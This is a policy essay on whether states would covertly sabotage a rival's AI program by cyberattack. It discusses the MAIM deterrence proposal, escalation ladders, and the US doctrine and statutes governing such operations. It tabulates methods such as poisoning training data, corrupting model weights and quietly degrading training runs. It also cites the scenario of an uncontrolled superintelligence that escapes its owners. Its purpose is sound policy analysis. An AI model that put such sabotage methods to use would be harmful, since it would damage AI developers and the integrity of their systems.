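# Offensive Cyber Doctrine and the Covert Sabotage of Rival AI Programs

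## The claim and the terms it depends on

Offensive cyber doctrine is the set of principles by which a government decides when its forces may enter foreign computer networks and what they may do there. Strategists who write about artificial intelligence have recently identified a new target for those forces, the program of a rival country that seems about to build AI powerful enough to decide the contest between the two countries. Most of this writing concerns the United States and China. A recurring claim is that the threatened state's first forcible step would be covert cyber sabotage. Its hackers would break into the rival's AI program and make it fail, and its leaders would turn to more overt measures only if that did not work.

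Oscar Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* comes close to stating this outright (ASI is artificial superintelligence). Delaney writes that China would "likely begin with cyberattacks and small-scale sabotage" rather than nuclear attacks on American power stations, and that this would leave time to negotiate a de-escalation. Delaney treats China as the saboteur because the United States leads in AI, but adds that the same logic would hold if the roles were swapped or if Russia took China's place.

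"Forcible" here means that the step damages or disrupts something the rival has. Spying on a laboratory, imposing export controls on chips, and trying to build the same thing faster do not count.

The feared technology is called either artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, or superintelligence, which *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) defines as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all of them. Neither term has an agreed threshold. The contributors to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the research organization RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, each define AGI their own way because the editors didn't ask for a common definition. Delaney doubts that a threshold would help much,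 because what matters is the size of the gap between rivals, and one that gets there a week early gains little.

### Preventive and preemptive action

Preventive action aims to stop a future shift in power when no attack by the rival is imminent. Preemptive action means striking first in the belief that the rival is about to attack. Bombing enemy aircraft as they fuel for a raid is preemptive, while bombing a half-built aircraft factory is preventive.

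The political scientist Jack Levy, in *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War*, traces the preventive motive to leaders who see their state declining relative to a rising adversary and fear the consequences. The strength of the motive depends partly on how fast they expect to decline, how far behind they expect to end up and how likely they think a later war is. A rival on the verge of superintelligence could worsen all three expectations at once.

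Sabotage of an AI program would be preventive in nearly every conceivable case, since training a model is not an attack on anybody. The literature is inconsistent on this point. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang write of "preventive sabotage" in their abstract, but *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, describes states threatening to sabotage "preemptively" any project that looks like an imminent threat to their survival. Their reason for the stronger word is that a bid for dominance through superintelligence can, in their view, itself count as an act of war, which would make disabling it self-defense. But only a capability is imminent in their scenario. An attack that uses it would come later, if at all, so "preventive" is the better description.

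Preventive action can also stop short of war. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) asked whether a race for AGI might tempt states into preventive war and judged the probability low in absolute terms. Their judgment leaves open what a state with the same motive would do short of war.

### One foothold, two uses

Cyber espionage is entering a network to copy information, without damaging or disrupting anything. Cyber sabotage is entering a network to damage, disrupt or degrade what it controls or computes. Both require access, meaning a working foothold in the target's network.

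The National Academies' *Technical and Operational Considerations in Cyberattack and Cyberexploitation* divides any such operation into three parts and illustrates them with a filing cabinet. The vulnerability is an easily picked lock. Access is a path to the cabinet, which is much easier to get if the cabinet is in a Washington office than if it is on the International Space Station. The payload is what the intruder does once the drawer is open, and it is the only technical difference between espionage and attack.

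Suppose a foreign intelligence service uses a phishing email to get the password of an engineer at an AI company. From her account, the intruders gain administrator rights on the servers that hold the company's training data and its partly trained model. For five months they send copies of files back to the service, which is espionage. The operation becomes sabotage when they receive new orders and use the same access to alter a small fraction of the data and slightly change some of the numbers in the saved model.

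The victim's trouble starts earlier, when it discovers the intrusion. An investigator who finds the intruders in month four can see that a hostile party has administrator rights but can't tell what it intends to do with them. Gary Brown (2015) bases a legal argument on this problem in *Cyber Espionage or Cyber Attack*. Almost no international law covers espionage, and states tolerate it, whereas the UN Charter forbids the use of force. Yet spying and an attack can look identical in a network until the very end. Even pure spying usually does a little damage, for instance when the intruder weakens the antivirus software or installs a back door to get in.

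States can exploit the overlap deliberately. Pre-positioning means gaining access in peacetime to be able to attack later. Brown places it in its own category between espionage and attack, and observes that a victim could see it as equivalent to planting explosives for future use.

The National Academies expect an adversary's most sensitive systems to be difficult, and sometimes practically impossible, to get into. An attacker who can't get in over the internet needs what the chapter calls close access, meaning an agent or supplier who installs something on site or tampers with equipment before the customer receives it. The attacker can also lose access without warning when the target disconnects a machine.

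A spy's payload has to run unnoticed, but secrecy is often far less important in an ordinary attack, according to the same chapter, because the victim will notice a wrecked system anyway. Someone who wants to ruin a training run and have its owners blame bad luck must both do damage and stay hidden. The damage can be subtle. Herbert Lin, a specialist in cyber policy, describes the aim of a cyberattack as making systems "unavailable or untrustworthy", and an AI model may be of little use to builders who no longer trust it, even if it runs perfectly.

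### Covert and merely secret

US law uses "covert" more narrowly than everyday speech, where it just means secret. The Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2022) gives the statutory definition of covert action as activity to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad in which the government intends that its role will not be apparent or publicly acknowledged. A covert operation therefore conceals the sponsor, while a clandestine operation, in Pentagon usage, conceals the activity itself.

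A data center fire that everyone can see but no one can trace to a government would be covert but not clandestine. A tap on a company's internal messages is clandestine. Quiet corruption of a training run would be both while it went undetected. If engineers found the tampering, the operation would be only covert, and whether it stayed covert would depend on attribution, which means establishing who carried it out.

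The label also determines who must be told in advance. A covert action generally requires a written finding by the president and prior notice to the congressional intelligence committees. The statute exempts "traditional military activities", even secret ones, and the organizations most likely to carry out cyber sabotage are cyber commands, which are military organizations that plan and carry out operations on computer networks. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025), US Cyber Command defends the Pentagon's networks, supports other commanders with cyberspace operations and defends the country against cyberattack.

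### What there is to sabotage

AI infrastructure is the data centers, chips, power supply, software, data and model files that developers use to train and run AI. Officials increasingly treat it as a single target. Sutton (2026), in testimony for the House Armed Services Committee, called it the "AI stack" and warned that an attacker could compromise models at every point in their supply chains, from training data to deployment. The table pairs each part with sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues mention.

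| Part | What it does | How a saboteur might strike it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | They perform the huge number of calculations that training and running a model require. | Make them fail more often; disrupt the software that copes with faulty ones |
| Data centers | They house the chips, connect them and keep them cool. | Attack the cooling systems |
| Power supply | It keeps the chips and the cooling running. | Attack a nearby power plant through its network |
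| Software | It runs the training process and spreads the work across the chips. | Degrade the process quietly, or delete the code |
| Training data | The model learns its abilities from this material. | Poison it with corrupted examples |
| Model files | They store the weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that make up the finished model. | Corrupt the weights |

Hendrycks and colleagues list chip factories, one step earlier in the supply chain, among the places where a well-placed or blackmailed insider could carry out sabotage. Taiwan is central to AI chip production, so such sabotage might take place on a third party's territory.

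The quieter methods in the table rely on the unpredictability of large training runs, which can disappoint even without sabotage. According to the paper, a saboteur who made a run turn out mediocre could therefore pass it off as an ordinary failure.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, made this scenario prominent. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit; Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They proposed that the major powers are entering a deterrence regime in which states answer a rival's bid for AI dominance with sabotage. They named it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, echoing mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because both would perish.

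Their reasoning starts from what a state could do with superintelligence, which would speed up every kind of military research at once and might yield what they call superweapons. Some of these would let a country dominate others while leaving nuclear deterrence intact, such as a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a state's critical infrastructure. Others might end nuclear deterrence, for example by revealing the position of every missile submarine. They call this second outcome a strategic monopoly.

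The most likely route there is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems take over AI research and design their own successors. The paper gives the example of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human pace and is copied 10,000 times. Even if the copies sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of development would fit into a year, and a modest lead could grow too large for rivals to close.

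The owners of a recursion could also lose control of it. The paper argues that this would be the default outcome if a state ran one at full speed with today's safeguards, and that an uncontrolled superintelligence would endanger every country, including the one that built it.

A rival state therefore faces two possible outcomes, both bad. If the leader keeps control of its superintelligence, the rival's survival depends on the leader's goodwill. If the leader loses control, everyone's survival is in doubt. Promises of peaceful intent help only in the first case, and Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that an American promise would reassure Russia, for example, even then. In the second case, they add, allies would have as much cause for alarm as enemies. The paper concludes that states will act to disable a threatening project instead of waiting to see whether the leader keeps control.

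It then argues that they could, because above-ground data centers have no defense against hypersonic missiles. Burying the data centers would make construction take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and insiders and hackers could still get at them. A government seeking a monopoly should therefore expect rivals to disable its project before completion, which ought to discourage it from trying. MAIM differs from its model, nuclear deterrence, in that it threatens to stop the project before any attack takes place rather than to retaliate afterward. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that it can therefore deter even if the victim never learns who was responsible.

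The paper arranges the possible actions on an escalation ladder. The lowest rung is espionage, which includes reading AI developers' workplace messages, getting into their personal devices, and watching their facilities. Next is covert sabotage, with hidden attacks that degrade training runs or make chips break down more often. Above it is overt sabotage, such as deleting code or an open cyberattack on a data center or its power plant. Then come physical strikes on data centers and power plants, and at the top broader hostilities, with large-scale attacks on many data centers or threats against assets unrelated to AI. The ladder oddly puts the theft of model weights on the covert-sabotage rung, although copying a file damages nothing and is espionage by the usual definition.

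Delaney divides the ladder differently. The bottom rung is cyberattacks on training runs and data centers. The next is physical sabotage that no one can attribute, such as paying local criminals to cut fiber-optic cables. The higher rungs are, in order, the assassination of leading researchers, conventional missile strikes, tactical nuclear strikes, and a nuclear detonation high in the atmosphere to burn out electronics across the continent. Delaney expects each rung to be much less likely than the one below it. Both ladders start their forcible rungs with cyber operations, but only the first ladder separates covert operations from open ones.

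### Prediction and advice

*Superintelligence Strategy* predicts what states will do in the section "MAIM Is the Default Regime". The next section, "How to Maintain a MAIM Regime", recommends ways for states to make the resulting standoff less dangerous. Delaney calls the two parts descriptive and normative MAIM and attributes some of the confusion in the debate to mixing them up.

The prediction varies slightly between versions. The paper holds that MAIM already describes the position of the AI superpowers, while the shorter TIME essay, *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, predicts that it will become the default as nations recognize the possibility.

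Philip Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) reaches a similar forecast through game theory. It first models the US–China race as a single-round Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each side does better by working against the other no matter what the other chooses, even though both would gain from cooperating. In this model, mutual cooperation brings the most economic growth, but mutual sabotage is the equilibrium. That follows from the structure of the game, so the open question is whether the real contest has the same payoffs.

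Delaney puts the descriptive half of the claim at roughly 25 percent by multiplying three probabilities: about 70 percent that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone had superintelligence, about 60 percent that China would then delay American AI by at least six months through attacks of some kind, and about 60 percent that the United States would back down. The estimate covers more than a covert first step, since it includes missiles as well as malware and requires the United States to back down.

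Hendrycks and colleagues also give advice, which a reader could accept or reject whether or not they believe the prediction. They want governments to spell out the escalation ladder to one another and build unfortified data centers far from cities. They want inspections that can distinguish a destabilizing project from an ordinary consumer service. They also urge states to develop more ways of disabling AI projects by cyberattack, so that no one needs to use missiles.

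The advice and the prediction even conflict on secrecy. A threat deters only if the other side knows about it, and the authors say each side's readiness to sabotage must be common knowledge. But the covert operation they predict works best when the victim doesn't notice it. The claim about a state's first forcible step is part of the prediction, so it can be judged separately from the advice.

### Five premises

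For covert cyber sabotage to be the first forcible step, five things have to hold:

1. A state comes to see a rival's AI program as intolerable.
2. Its doctrine and law allow cyber sabotage.
3. Its cyber organizations push for action.
4. Sabotage would delay the rival enough to matter.
5. Its leaders expect sabotage to be safer than the alternatives.

The first premise is about perception. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, distinguishes what AGI could do from what decision-makers believe it could do, and argues that the danger lies in the belief. A disarming first strike with AGI may be technically unrealistic, but fear that a rival is close to being able to launch one could still prompt preventive action.

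The second premise concerns what a government's own rules permit in peacetime against a target that may well be a private company. The third is separate because an organization may be allowed to act without wanting to. It concerns a possible bias toward action, meaning an organization's tendency to favor operating over waiting beyond what the merits of the case justify. Hendrycks and Khoja assume something like this bias when they write that a cyber command "does not need much excuse to develop attacks against AI data centers", because preparing to disrupt a rival's technology is its job even when little is at stake. But developing an attack is only pre-positioning, and the premise also requires the organization to press for using what it has built.

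Testing the fourth premise requires a standard, and Delaney's six months is one candidate. The usual precedent is Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant. Strictly, a prediction about behavior requires only that leaders believe sabotage would work, since governments do act on false beliefs. Whether it would actually work affects what happens afterward, including whether they would try again.

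The fifth premise compares sabotage with the alternatives, which include waiting, racing, negotiating, stealing the rival's model and bombing its data centers. Each carries risks. Sabotage looks attractive largely because it might stay hidden. The RAND and Perry World House volume notes that a large physical strike would be obvious, while cyberattacks, sabotage and assassinations could remain covert, which would undermine any threat to punish the attacker. Critics of MAIM dispute this premise and the fourth.

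## What US persistent-engagement doctrine permits

The United States' rules on peacetime cyber sabotage are easier to check than any other government's, because its statutes are public, as are summaries of its military cyber strategies. The president's central order on the subject is classified. American cyber forces have very wide permission to operate inside foreign networks, but the published reason for most of that permission is that other countries' hackers are attacking American networks, which a laboratory training a powerful model isn't doing.

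### Why Cyber Command stopped waiting

In spring 2018 General Paul Nakasone, then the head of US Cyber Command, released a "command vision" that called for continuous operations against foreign adversaries, a concept the command named persistent engagement. Adversaries were already constantly breaking into US networks. The legal scholar Robert Chesney writes in *The Domestic Legal Framework for US Military Cyber Operations* that the novelty was Nakasone's insistence that the command could leave its own networks and meet adversaries "as close as possible to the origin of adversary activity".

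The scholars Michael Fischerkeller, Emily Goldman and Richard Harknett supplied much of the reasoning. In his foreword to their 2022 book, *Cyber Persistence Theory*, Nakasone credited them with laying the foundation for the command's approach by 2016. Their influence continues. Peterson reported in *All Sides Accept Some Level Of Compromise Of Critical Infrastructure* that Goldman was joining the cyber office of the Trump administration's National Security Council.

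Persistent-engagement theory starts from the structure of networks, which *How Strategy Must Align to Strategic Environments* (Harknett, 2023) describes as interconnected, in constant contact, and built on changing technology that always has weaknesses an outsider can exploit. A state can therefore look for an opening in a rival's network and take what it wants without crossing a border, threatening anyone or waiting for a war.

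The theorists argue that most states use cyber operations to make limited gains at a target's expense, which they keep because the target doesn't notice the loss or is unable or unwilling to respond. They call such a gain a cyber fait accompli. Suppose hackers copy the designs of a jet engine from an American contractor. The contractor finds out two years later, and no president will go to war over the theft. But a few hundred such thefts might change which country builds the better aircraft. In *Initiative Persistence as the Central Approach for US Cyber Strategy*, Fischerkeller and Harknett (2021) warned that the United States was losing relative advantage to cyber campaigns against its political, economic, social and organizational power. They considered better network defense essential but not enough to reverse the loss.

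Harknett argues that defense falls short because its effects don't last. A defender who expels an intruder hardly reduces the intruder's ability to come back. Attrition eventually ended the offensives at Verdun in the First World War, but Harknett sees no equivalent in cyberspace. In his view, a state can be secure there only by keeping the initiative, which means finding weaknesses before its adversaries do and repeatedly disrupting their work.

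Deterrence, by contrast, works by persuading an adversary not to attack. Nuclear powers relied on it because they couldn't defend against each other's weapons, and it worked because no one doubted how destructive a nuclear war would be. Hackers face no comparable threat. According to a review of the book in War on the Rocks, an online defense magazine, the usual American threats involve violence out of proportion to the harm that cyber operations do, so they don't deter those operations.

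Persistent engagement therefore fits poorly with MAIM, which depends on a threat that rivals know about. Under persistent engagement, a state acts without making a threat, and it may gain most when the other side never finds out. The doctrine is much more consistent with the prediction by Hendrycks and colleagues that states will quietly sabotage one another's projects than with their hope that the prospect of sabotage will restrain everyone.

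Defend forward, which the Pentagon announced in its 2018 cyber strategy, is its policy of disrupting hostile cyber operations where they originate, even when they fall well short of war. It is part of persistent engagement, which also covers work at home, such as making American networks more resilient. Harknett stresses that "forward" refers to time as well as place, so the aim is to blunt an operation before it reaches the United States.

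Some of what Cyber Command has done under this policy is innocuous, such as sending teams to Macedonia, Ukraine and Montenegro to help those countries defend their networks. Around the 2018 midterm elections it went further and disrupted the networks of the Internet Research Agency, the Russian troll farm notorious for its propaganda during the 2016 election. It also messaged individual Russian hackers to tell them the United States had identified them. Chesney reports that some observers considered "defend forward" a euphemism for offense. A Chinese scholar who had been a colonel in the People's Liberation Army called the new posture destabilizing. Harknett replies that "active is not aggressive". Either way, the policy's targets were people and networks already involved in operations against the United States.

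### Who may order what

Congress endorsed offensive cyber operations well before 2018. According to the Congressional Research Service, the defense authorization act for fiscal 2012 affirmed that the Pentagon may conduct them at the president's direction to defend the nation, its allies and its interests. These operations are subject to the same policies and laws as the use of conventional weapons, including the law of armed conflict.

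In 2018 President Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 (NSPM-13) to speed up the approval of cyber operations. It reportedly replaced an Obama administration directive, and its text is classified. According to the Congressional Research Service, a Joint Staff official described it as delegating to the secretary of defense "certain cyberspace authorities to do cyber effects operations for a particular mission". Cyber effects operations disrupt or damage systems or data, rather than copying data. *Some Considerations for Conducting Legal Reviews of U.S. Military Cyber Operations* (2020) describes the delegated authorities as "well-defined" and the operations as time-sensitive. It seems that the president approves a kind of mission in advance and the secretary can approve individual operations within it. Outsiders don't know which missions presidents have delegated, so they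 can't rule out one that concerns foreign AI.

The secretary's control can also restrain operations. In March 2025 the secretary reportedly ordered Cyber Command to pause offensive operations against Russia for a day, though the Pentagon reportedly denied any such order.

Secrecy raised a separate legal problem. A military operation that the government hides and doesn't intend to acknowledge closely resembles covert action, so whether it needed a presidential finding depended on whether it qualified for the exemption for traditional military activities. It was unclear which cyber operations, if any, counted as traditional. Watford (2023), in *A New Framework for Cyber Operations*, points out that military activity and intelligence collection are hard to tell apart in cyberspace, although approval and oversight both depend on how an operation is classified.

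Congress settled the question for the military in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2019, which amended section 394 of Title 10, the part of federal law that governs the armed forces. That section, *Authorities concerning military cyber operations*, now provides that a clandestine military operation in cyberspace "shall be considered a traditional military activity". Its definition of "clandestine" covers operations that the government intends not to be "apparent or acknowledged publicly", which is almost the wording of the covert-action statute. Cyber Command might therefore be able to secretly corrupt a foreign company's data without the presidential finding that the CIA would need.

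To qualify, an operation must be authorized by the president or the secretary of defense and serve a purpose listed in the statute. It may defend against attacks or malicious cyber activities, support information operations, or form part of a military plan that the president or the secretary has approved "in anticipation of hostilities or as directed by the President or the Secretary". The grammar leaves some doubt about whether direction is enough without a plan, but this hardly matters because a secretary who wants an operation can approve a plan for it.

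Section 394 has limits. It refers to defending the United States and its allies. It establishes which legal rules apply to a secret operation, but it states that it does not authorize any specific operation, so permission must come from another source.

Section 1642 of the same act is one source of permission. It allows Cyber Command to take "appropriate and proportional action in foreign cyberspace" to disrupt, defeat and deter attacks. The president and the secretary of defense, or their deputies, must first determine that Russia, China, North Korea or Iran is conducting an active, systematic and ongoing campaign of cyberattacks against the American government or people. In 2022 Congress added a similar provision that lets the president respond through Cyber Command to campaigns by any foreign power against the government or critical infrastructure.

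Operations outside those provisions aren't necessarily illegal, because the president also has constitutional authority as commander in chief. In Chesney's reading, section 1642 removes doubts about the president's power without conceding that they were justified. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, holds that a president needs approval from Congress only for military action that amounts to "war", and it judges this largely by the danger to American troops over a sustained period. Hackers working from the United States face no such danger, so almost no cyber operation is a war by that test, although Chesney allows that cutting off electricity to a large population for a long time might be an exception. The executive branch's reading of the War Powers Resolution, which limits hostilities without congressional approval to sixty days, leads to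 the same result.

Chesney has reservations about this reasoning. It made sense when a president could project force only by sending people into danger, but technology keeps expanding what a president can do without that. If the law is supposed to guard against escalation, the safety of the attacker's personnel is a poor measure of that risk.

| Operation | Who approves it | What Congress learns |
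|---|---|---|
| Military cyber operation within a mission delegated under NSPM-13 | The secretary of defense | Quarterly briefing, plus prompt notice if the operation is sensitive |
| Response to a campaign of attacks by Russia, China, North Korea or Iran under section 1642 | The president and the secretary, or their deputies, must find that the two conditions hold | The same |
| Other secret military cyber operation | The president or the secretary | The same |
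| Covert action | The president, in a written finding | Notice to the intelligence committees, generally in advance |

Sabotage of an AI program would surely count as sensitive under the notification statute. PolicyRisk's guide to the statute, *Title 10, §395*, lists criteria that include a chance of political retaliation, a chance of unintended detection, and medium or high collateral effects. Congress would therefore learn of a military operation too, but the notice would go to its defense committees, and no statute would require the president's signature.

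In 1974 Congress barred the CIA from spending money on covert action without a presidential finding, so that presidents could no longer claim ignorance of it. Chesney argues that a president who must take personal responsibility in writing has a stronger incentive to screen out bad ideas. Administrations responded by building a vetting process around the finding, in which agencies such as the State Department can object. This process is slower and probably blocks a few good ideas too. An operation ordered through the Pentagon may get similar scrutiny if the president insists, but the covert-action statute doesn't guarantee it.

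### From defending networks to offering options

The Department of Defense's *DoD Cyber Strategy 2018 Summary* (2018) is best known for "defend forward", under which cyber forces would disrupt other countries' hackers outside war. It also committed the military to using offensive cyber capabilities "across the full spectrum of conflict" and to exploiting enemy forces' dependence on computer networks. In war, cyber forces would help defeat other countries' armies.

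The Pentagon's 2023 strategy kept this arrangement, and the main change was greater confidence. *Department of Defense overhauls cyber strategy* (Blair-Frasier, 2023) reported that the strategy built on the 2018 document and drew on years of operational experience.

The White House strategy of March 6, 2026 was more combative. CSIS's *What Does the New Cyber Strategy Really Mean?* welcomed its more aggressive and proactive policy, but judged it more a statement of goals than a strategy because it doesn't match resources to those goals. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) counted three pages of substance, compared with 26 in the White House's 2018 strategy and about 34 in its 2023 strategy, and noted a promise that responses to cyber threats would not be limited to the "cyber realm". The strategy is too short to settle who may attack what. *Brief, Bold and Beautiful?* (2026), from the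 British defense institute RUSI, questioned how its ambition would translate into practice. General Joshua Rudd, the current commander, was more confident, telling senators in *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd* (2026) that the strategy "affords additional operational latitude", but he didn't specify what his forces could now do that they couldn't before.

Operations had meanwhile moved ahead of the documents. Cyber Command took part in Operation Absolute Resolve, the American raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Rudd credits its personnel with integrating "cyber effects and intelligence" into the mission. President Trump attributed power outages during the raid to a cyberattack. Outside experts cited in *Pentagon cyber chief* (Otto, 2026) were more cautious. They thought cyber operations may have contributed, but that the visible physical attacks alone could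 explain the outages.

The role of cyber operations in the campaign against Iran, Operation Epic Fury, is even less clear. Rudd's statement mentions "options" for policymakers and help with the cyber defenses of Israel and other partners, but describes no attack. Officials still cite both Venezuela and Iran as models for combining cyber operations with conventional force. The United States used force openly in both cases, so they are evidence about wartime practice but provide little evidence about a secret attack on a country with which the United States is at peace.

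An earlier operation against Iran is a closer precedent, though Iran had fired first. In summer 2019, after Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, Cyber Command disrupted Iranian systems while the White House was reportedly considering missile strikes. Chesney does not class the operation as defend forward, because it had nothing to do with stopping Iranian hackers. The president used a cyberattack as a milder substitute for bombs.

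Katherine Sutton, the assistant secretary who oversees the Pentagon's cyber policy, has turned that kind of use into a general principle. In April 2026 Sutton told the House Armed Services Committee that "a purely defensive posture is no longer sufficient" and that the president needs options across the range from crisis to war. Otto reports that Sutton said in September that cyber operations are more than a "cyber-on-cyber tool" and can give leaders options below the level of armed conflict "before having to move forward to our kinetic options". Sutton is now publicly recommending the same order of steps as Delaney's ladder and that of Hendrycks and colleagues, with cyberattacks before missiles, though Sutton was speaking about conflict in general and did not mention attacking AI programs.

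In August 2026, the administration also authorized private companies to join government-directed operations against transnational groups (Coker, 2026, *Trump Authorizes Private Sector Participation in Offensive Cyber Operations*). Defense One described this as privateering, after the private ships that governments once licensed to attack enemy merchants (Tucker, 2026, *As warfare becomes engineering, the era of the digital mercenary dawns*). The companies must pass vetting, the government must approve each operation, and the targets are foreign cybercriminals. The Justice Department was still working out the rules in September (DiMolfetta, 2026, *New FBI cyber strategy seeks faster action against hackers, larger industry role*). The decision doesn't cover operations against a Chinese AI company, which isn't a criminal gang. It matters here mainly because critics warned of new risks of escalation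 and mistaken attribution, which would grow with each additional private operator.

The Pentagon's first full cyber strategy since 2023 seemed imminent at the beginning of September 2026, when Defense One's *Pentagon cyber strategy expected as soon as next week, sources say* cited three people who knew of the plan. The strategy was meant to turn the White House's goals into military priorities, integrate cyber operations with every other kind of warfare, and reorganize the cyber forces. A contractor's job advertisement mentioned an action plan with about nine initiatives and 34 lines of effort. As of early December, the Pentagon had apparently not released the strategy, so it is unknown whether it treats foreign AI programs as targets. A public version might well omit that information.

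### Three test cases

Defend forward is meant for targets such as a server in China from which hackers are attacking American power companies. The server is a source of malicious cyber activity, and disabling it would stop harm that is already under way. If the attacks are part of a systematic campaign by the Chinese state, section 1642 explicitly applies, and the secretary of defense may well be able to approve the operation under authority that the president has delegated. Officials would still have to consider the risk to others, for instance if the hackers had hijacked a hospital's machine, but they wouldn't need a new policy.

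If a Chinese laboratory's hackers were copying model weights from an American AI company, the theft would be a very good example of what the theorists call a fait accompli, since it might transfer the product of years of research at once. A partial precedent dates from April 2020, when senators from both parties wrote to Nakasone about foreign hacking of pandemic research and asked the command to consider defending forward against it. Chesney takes the letter to mean that the senators wanted American operators inside the hackers' networks, at least to identify the activity and, if necessary, to shut it down.

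These laws apply a little less clearly here than to the server. Section 1642 requires "attacks", but copying files is espionage, which states traditionally tolerate. Section 394 mentions responses to malicious cyber activity by a "foreign power", a term from surveillance law that may not cover a laboratory stealing on its own account unless the Chinese government directs it. However, the section lists such responses only as one example of defending the country. A laboratory could also train its model on the answers an American chatbot gives to ordinary customers, which the American company would call theft even though no one had broken into a system.

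The doctrine clearly permits Cyber Command to cut off the thieves' access and disable the servers they work from. Deleting the stolen weights can be defended as undoing the fait accompli. If the laboratory has already used the stolen model as the starting point for a larger one, Cyber Command could argue that ruining the new training run would deny the thief the benefit of the theft. That argument gets weaker as the laboratory adds more of its own work, and it doesn't justify touching a different model that the laboratory built honestly. The requirement of proportionality also favors limiting the response to the theft and its proceeds.

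In the last case, a Chinese laboratory is training a model that American intelligence expects to give China a decisive lead, but it has stolen nothing and attacked no one. Persistent engagement, as Cyber Command defined it in 2018, aims "to thwart adversary cyberspace campaigns", and the laboratory is not conducting one. Defend forward disrupts malicious activity at its source, but a training run is a calculation that a company performs on its own computers. The doctrine's published justification therefore does not cover sabotaging the run.

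China's other activities might count as the ongoing campaign that section 1642 requires, but sabotaging a Chinese AI program would be hard to justify as a response to them. Sutton's testimony describes Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group that has pre-positioned itself in American critical infrastructure, and China is one of the countries the section names. The section permits action to disrupt, defeat and deter the campaign, however, and wrecking a training run in Hangzhou would not remove Volt Typhoon from that infrastructure. It could deter as a punishment only if the Chinese government knew that it was being punished and why, so covert sabotage that the government mistook for bad luck would have no deterrent effect.

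The third case requires a separate decision that the United States will forcibly prevent China from acquiring a capability, even though China isn't attacking with it. This is a decision for preventive action, in the sense used earlier, and it belongs to the president. The president can sign a covert-action finding, probably for the CIA, and notify the intelligence committees, or can order Cyber Command to act under the commander in chief's constitutional authority. If Cyber Command acts, the open-ended clause in section 394 would let the Pentagon treat the operation as a traditional military activity. Both routes look available under domestic law as the executive branch reads it, but Brown's distinction between espionage and force would weigh against the operation under international law.

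On paper, the secretary of defense could order the sabotage of a rival AI program without the president, because Section 394 refers to "the President or the Secretary". But the 2012 provision on offensive operations refers to direction by the president, and people who have described NSPM-13 speak of particular missions with defined limits. Such an order would be very surprising, since a secretary who attacked a nuclear-armed country's most valued technology on delegated authority would be taking an extraordinary personal risk.

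Congress has once before dealt with a target whose main offense had nothing to do with computers. In 2023 it passed a provision that lets the Pentagon conduct cyber operations against Mexican criminal organizations that smuggle drugs, weapons or people across the border. Lawmakers apparently found it useful to name such a target explicitly, but they have not named any foreign AI program.

The further decision concerns only the sabotage itself. Section 394 affirms that military cyber activity short of hostilities includes "preparation of the environment", and its definition of clandestine operations covers preparatory actions. Chesney points out that anyone who expects to disrupt a network must first establish and maintain access. American operators could thus spend years inside a Chinese laboratory's systems, as spies or in preparation for a possible conflict, and might finish the hardest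 technical work before any president considered damaging anything.

### How far "initiative" can stretch

Some readers of the doctrine will think this boundary is too neat. Under the theory behind persistent engagement, states should keep "setting and maintaining the conditions of security in their favor", in Harknett's words, and exploitation is defined as using code against others' vulnerabilities to gain strategic advantage. Neither the goal nor the definition requires the target to have attacked first. Another essay in War on the Rocks describes seizing the initiative as the approach's core principle. Covertly spoiling a training run would also be a nearly perfect fait accompli, a unilateral gain that the saboteur keeps because the victim never learns of it.

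Official documents also contain language that could be read to permit sabotage of a rival's AI program. The 2022 National Defense Strategy, which Harknett quotes, called for "limiting, frustrating, disrupting competitor activities that seriously affect US interests", and those activities need not involve hacking. Rudd's posture statement ties future military advantage to building and using AI models quickly "while also denying similar advantages to adversaries". The same sentence specifies adversaries who seek to exploit American systems and data, but a planner could easily overlook that qualification.

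In its most serious form, the argument is that the model itself is a cyberweapon. Sutton testified that hackers in China and three other countries already use AI in their operations. The Pentagon and the National Security Agency, which Rudd also directs, are acquiring commercial models that find software flaws and automate parts of an attack. The agency's deputy director wants access to "all the models", according to Defense One. A Chinese model good enough to decide China's contest with the United States would presumably also be the most capable hacking tool in the world. If "forward" refers to time as well as place, disrupting its attacks might mean acting while the model is still in training.

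Since 2018, Cyber Command has defended its operations on the ground that adversaries are already active in American networks, so the only choice is where to confront them. Some people in government would probably be persuaded that this reasoning also permits sabotaging a Chinese AI model in training, because China's hackers may one day use it. That argument is worth taking seriously, but it treats a future capability as if it were current activity, when a model in training isn't yet being used in anyone's networks. If possible future use makes the model a fair target, then so are the chip factories that supply the laboratory and the university that trained its engineers, and it becomes hard to name anything that "defending forward" would exclude.

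The theory behind persistent engagement also counts against stretching it to cover the sabotage of rival AI programs. A fait accompli is by definition a limited gain, and the theorists say states tolerate such gains partly because the target is unwilling to respond. Sabotage that kept China from a decisive technology would be far from limited, and if China found out, its leaders would be under great pressure to respond. Critics who want the United States to be tougher on China aren't asking for such sabotage either. Ferren, in *Trump's Cyber Strategy Falls Short on China, Iran, and the Threats*, doubts that the administration is prepared for the Chinese operators already inside American infrastructure. Ferren, Segal and Doshi, in *The Cyber Gap*, propose imposing costs on Chinese hacking operations, which amounts to asking for more "defend forward" in its original sense.

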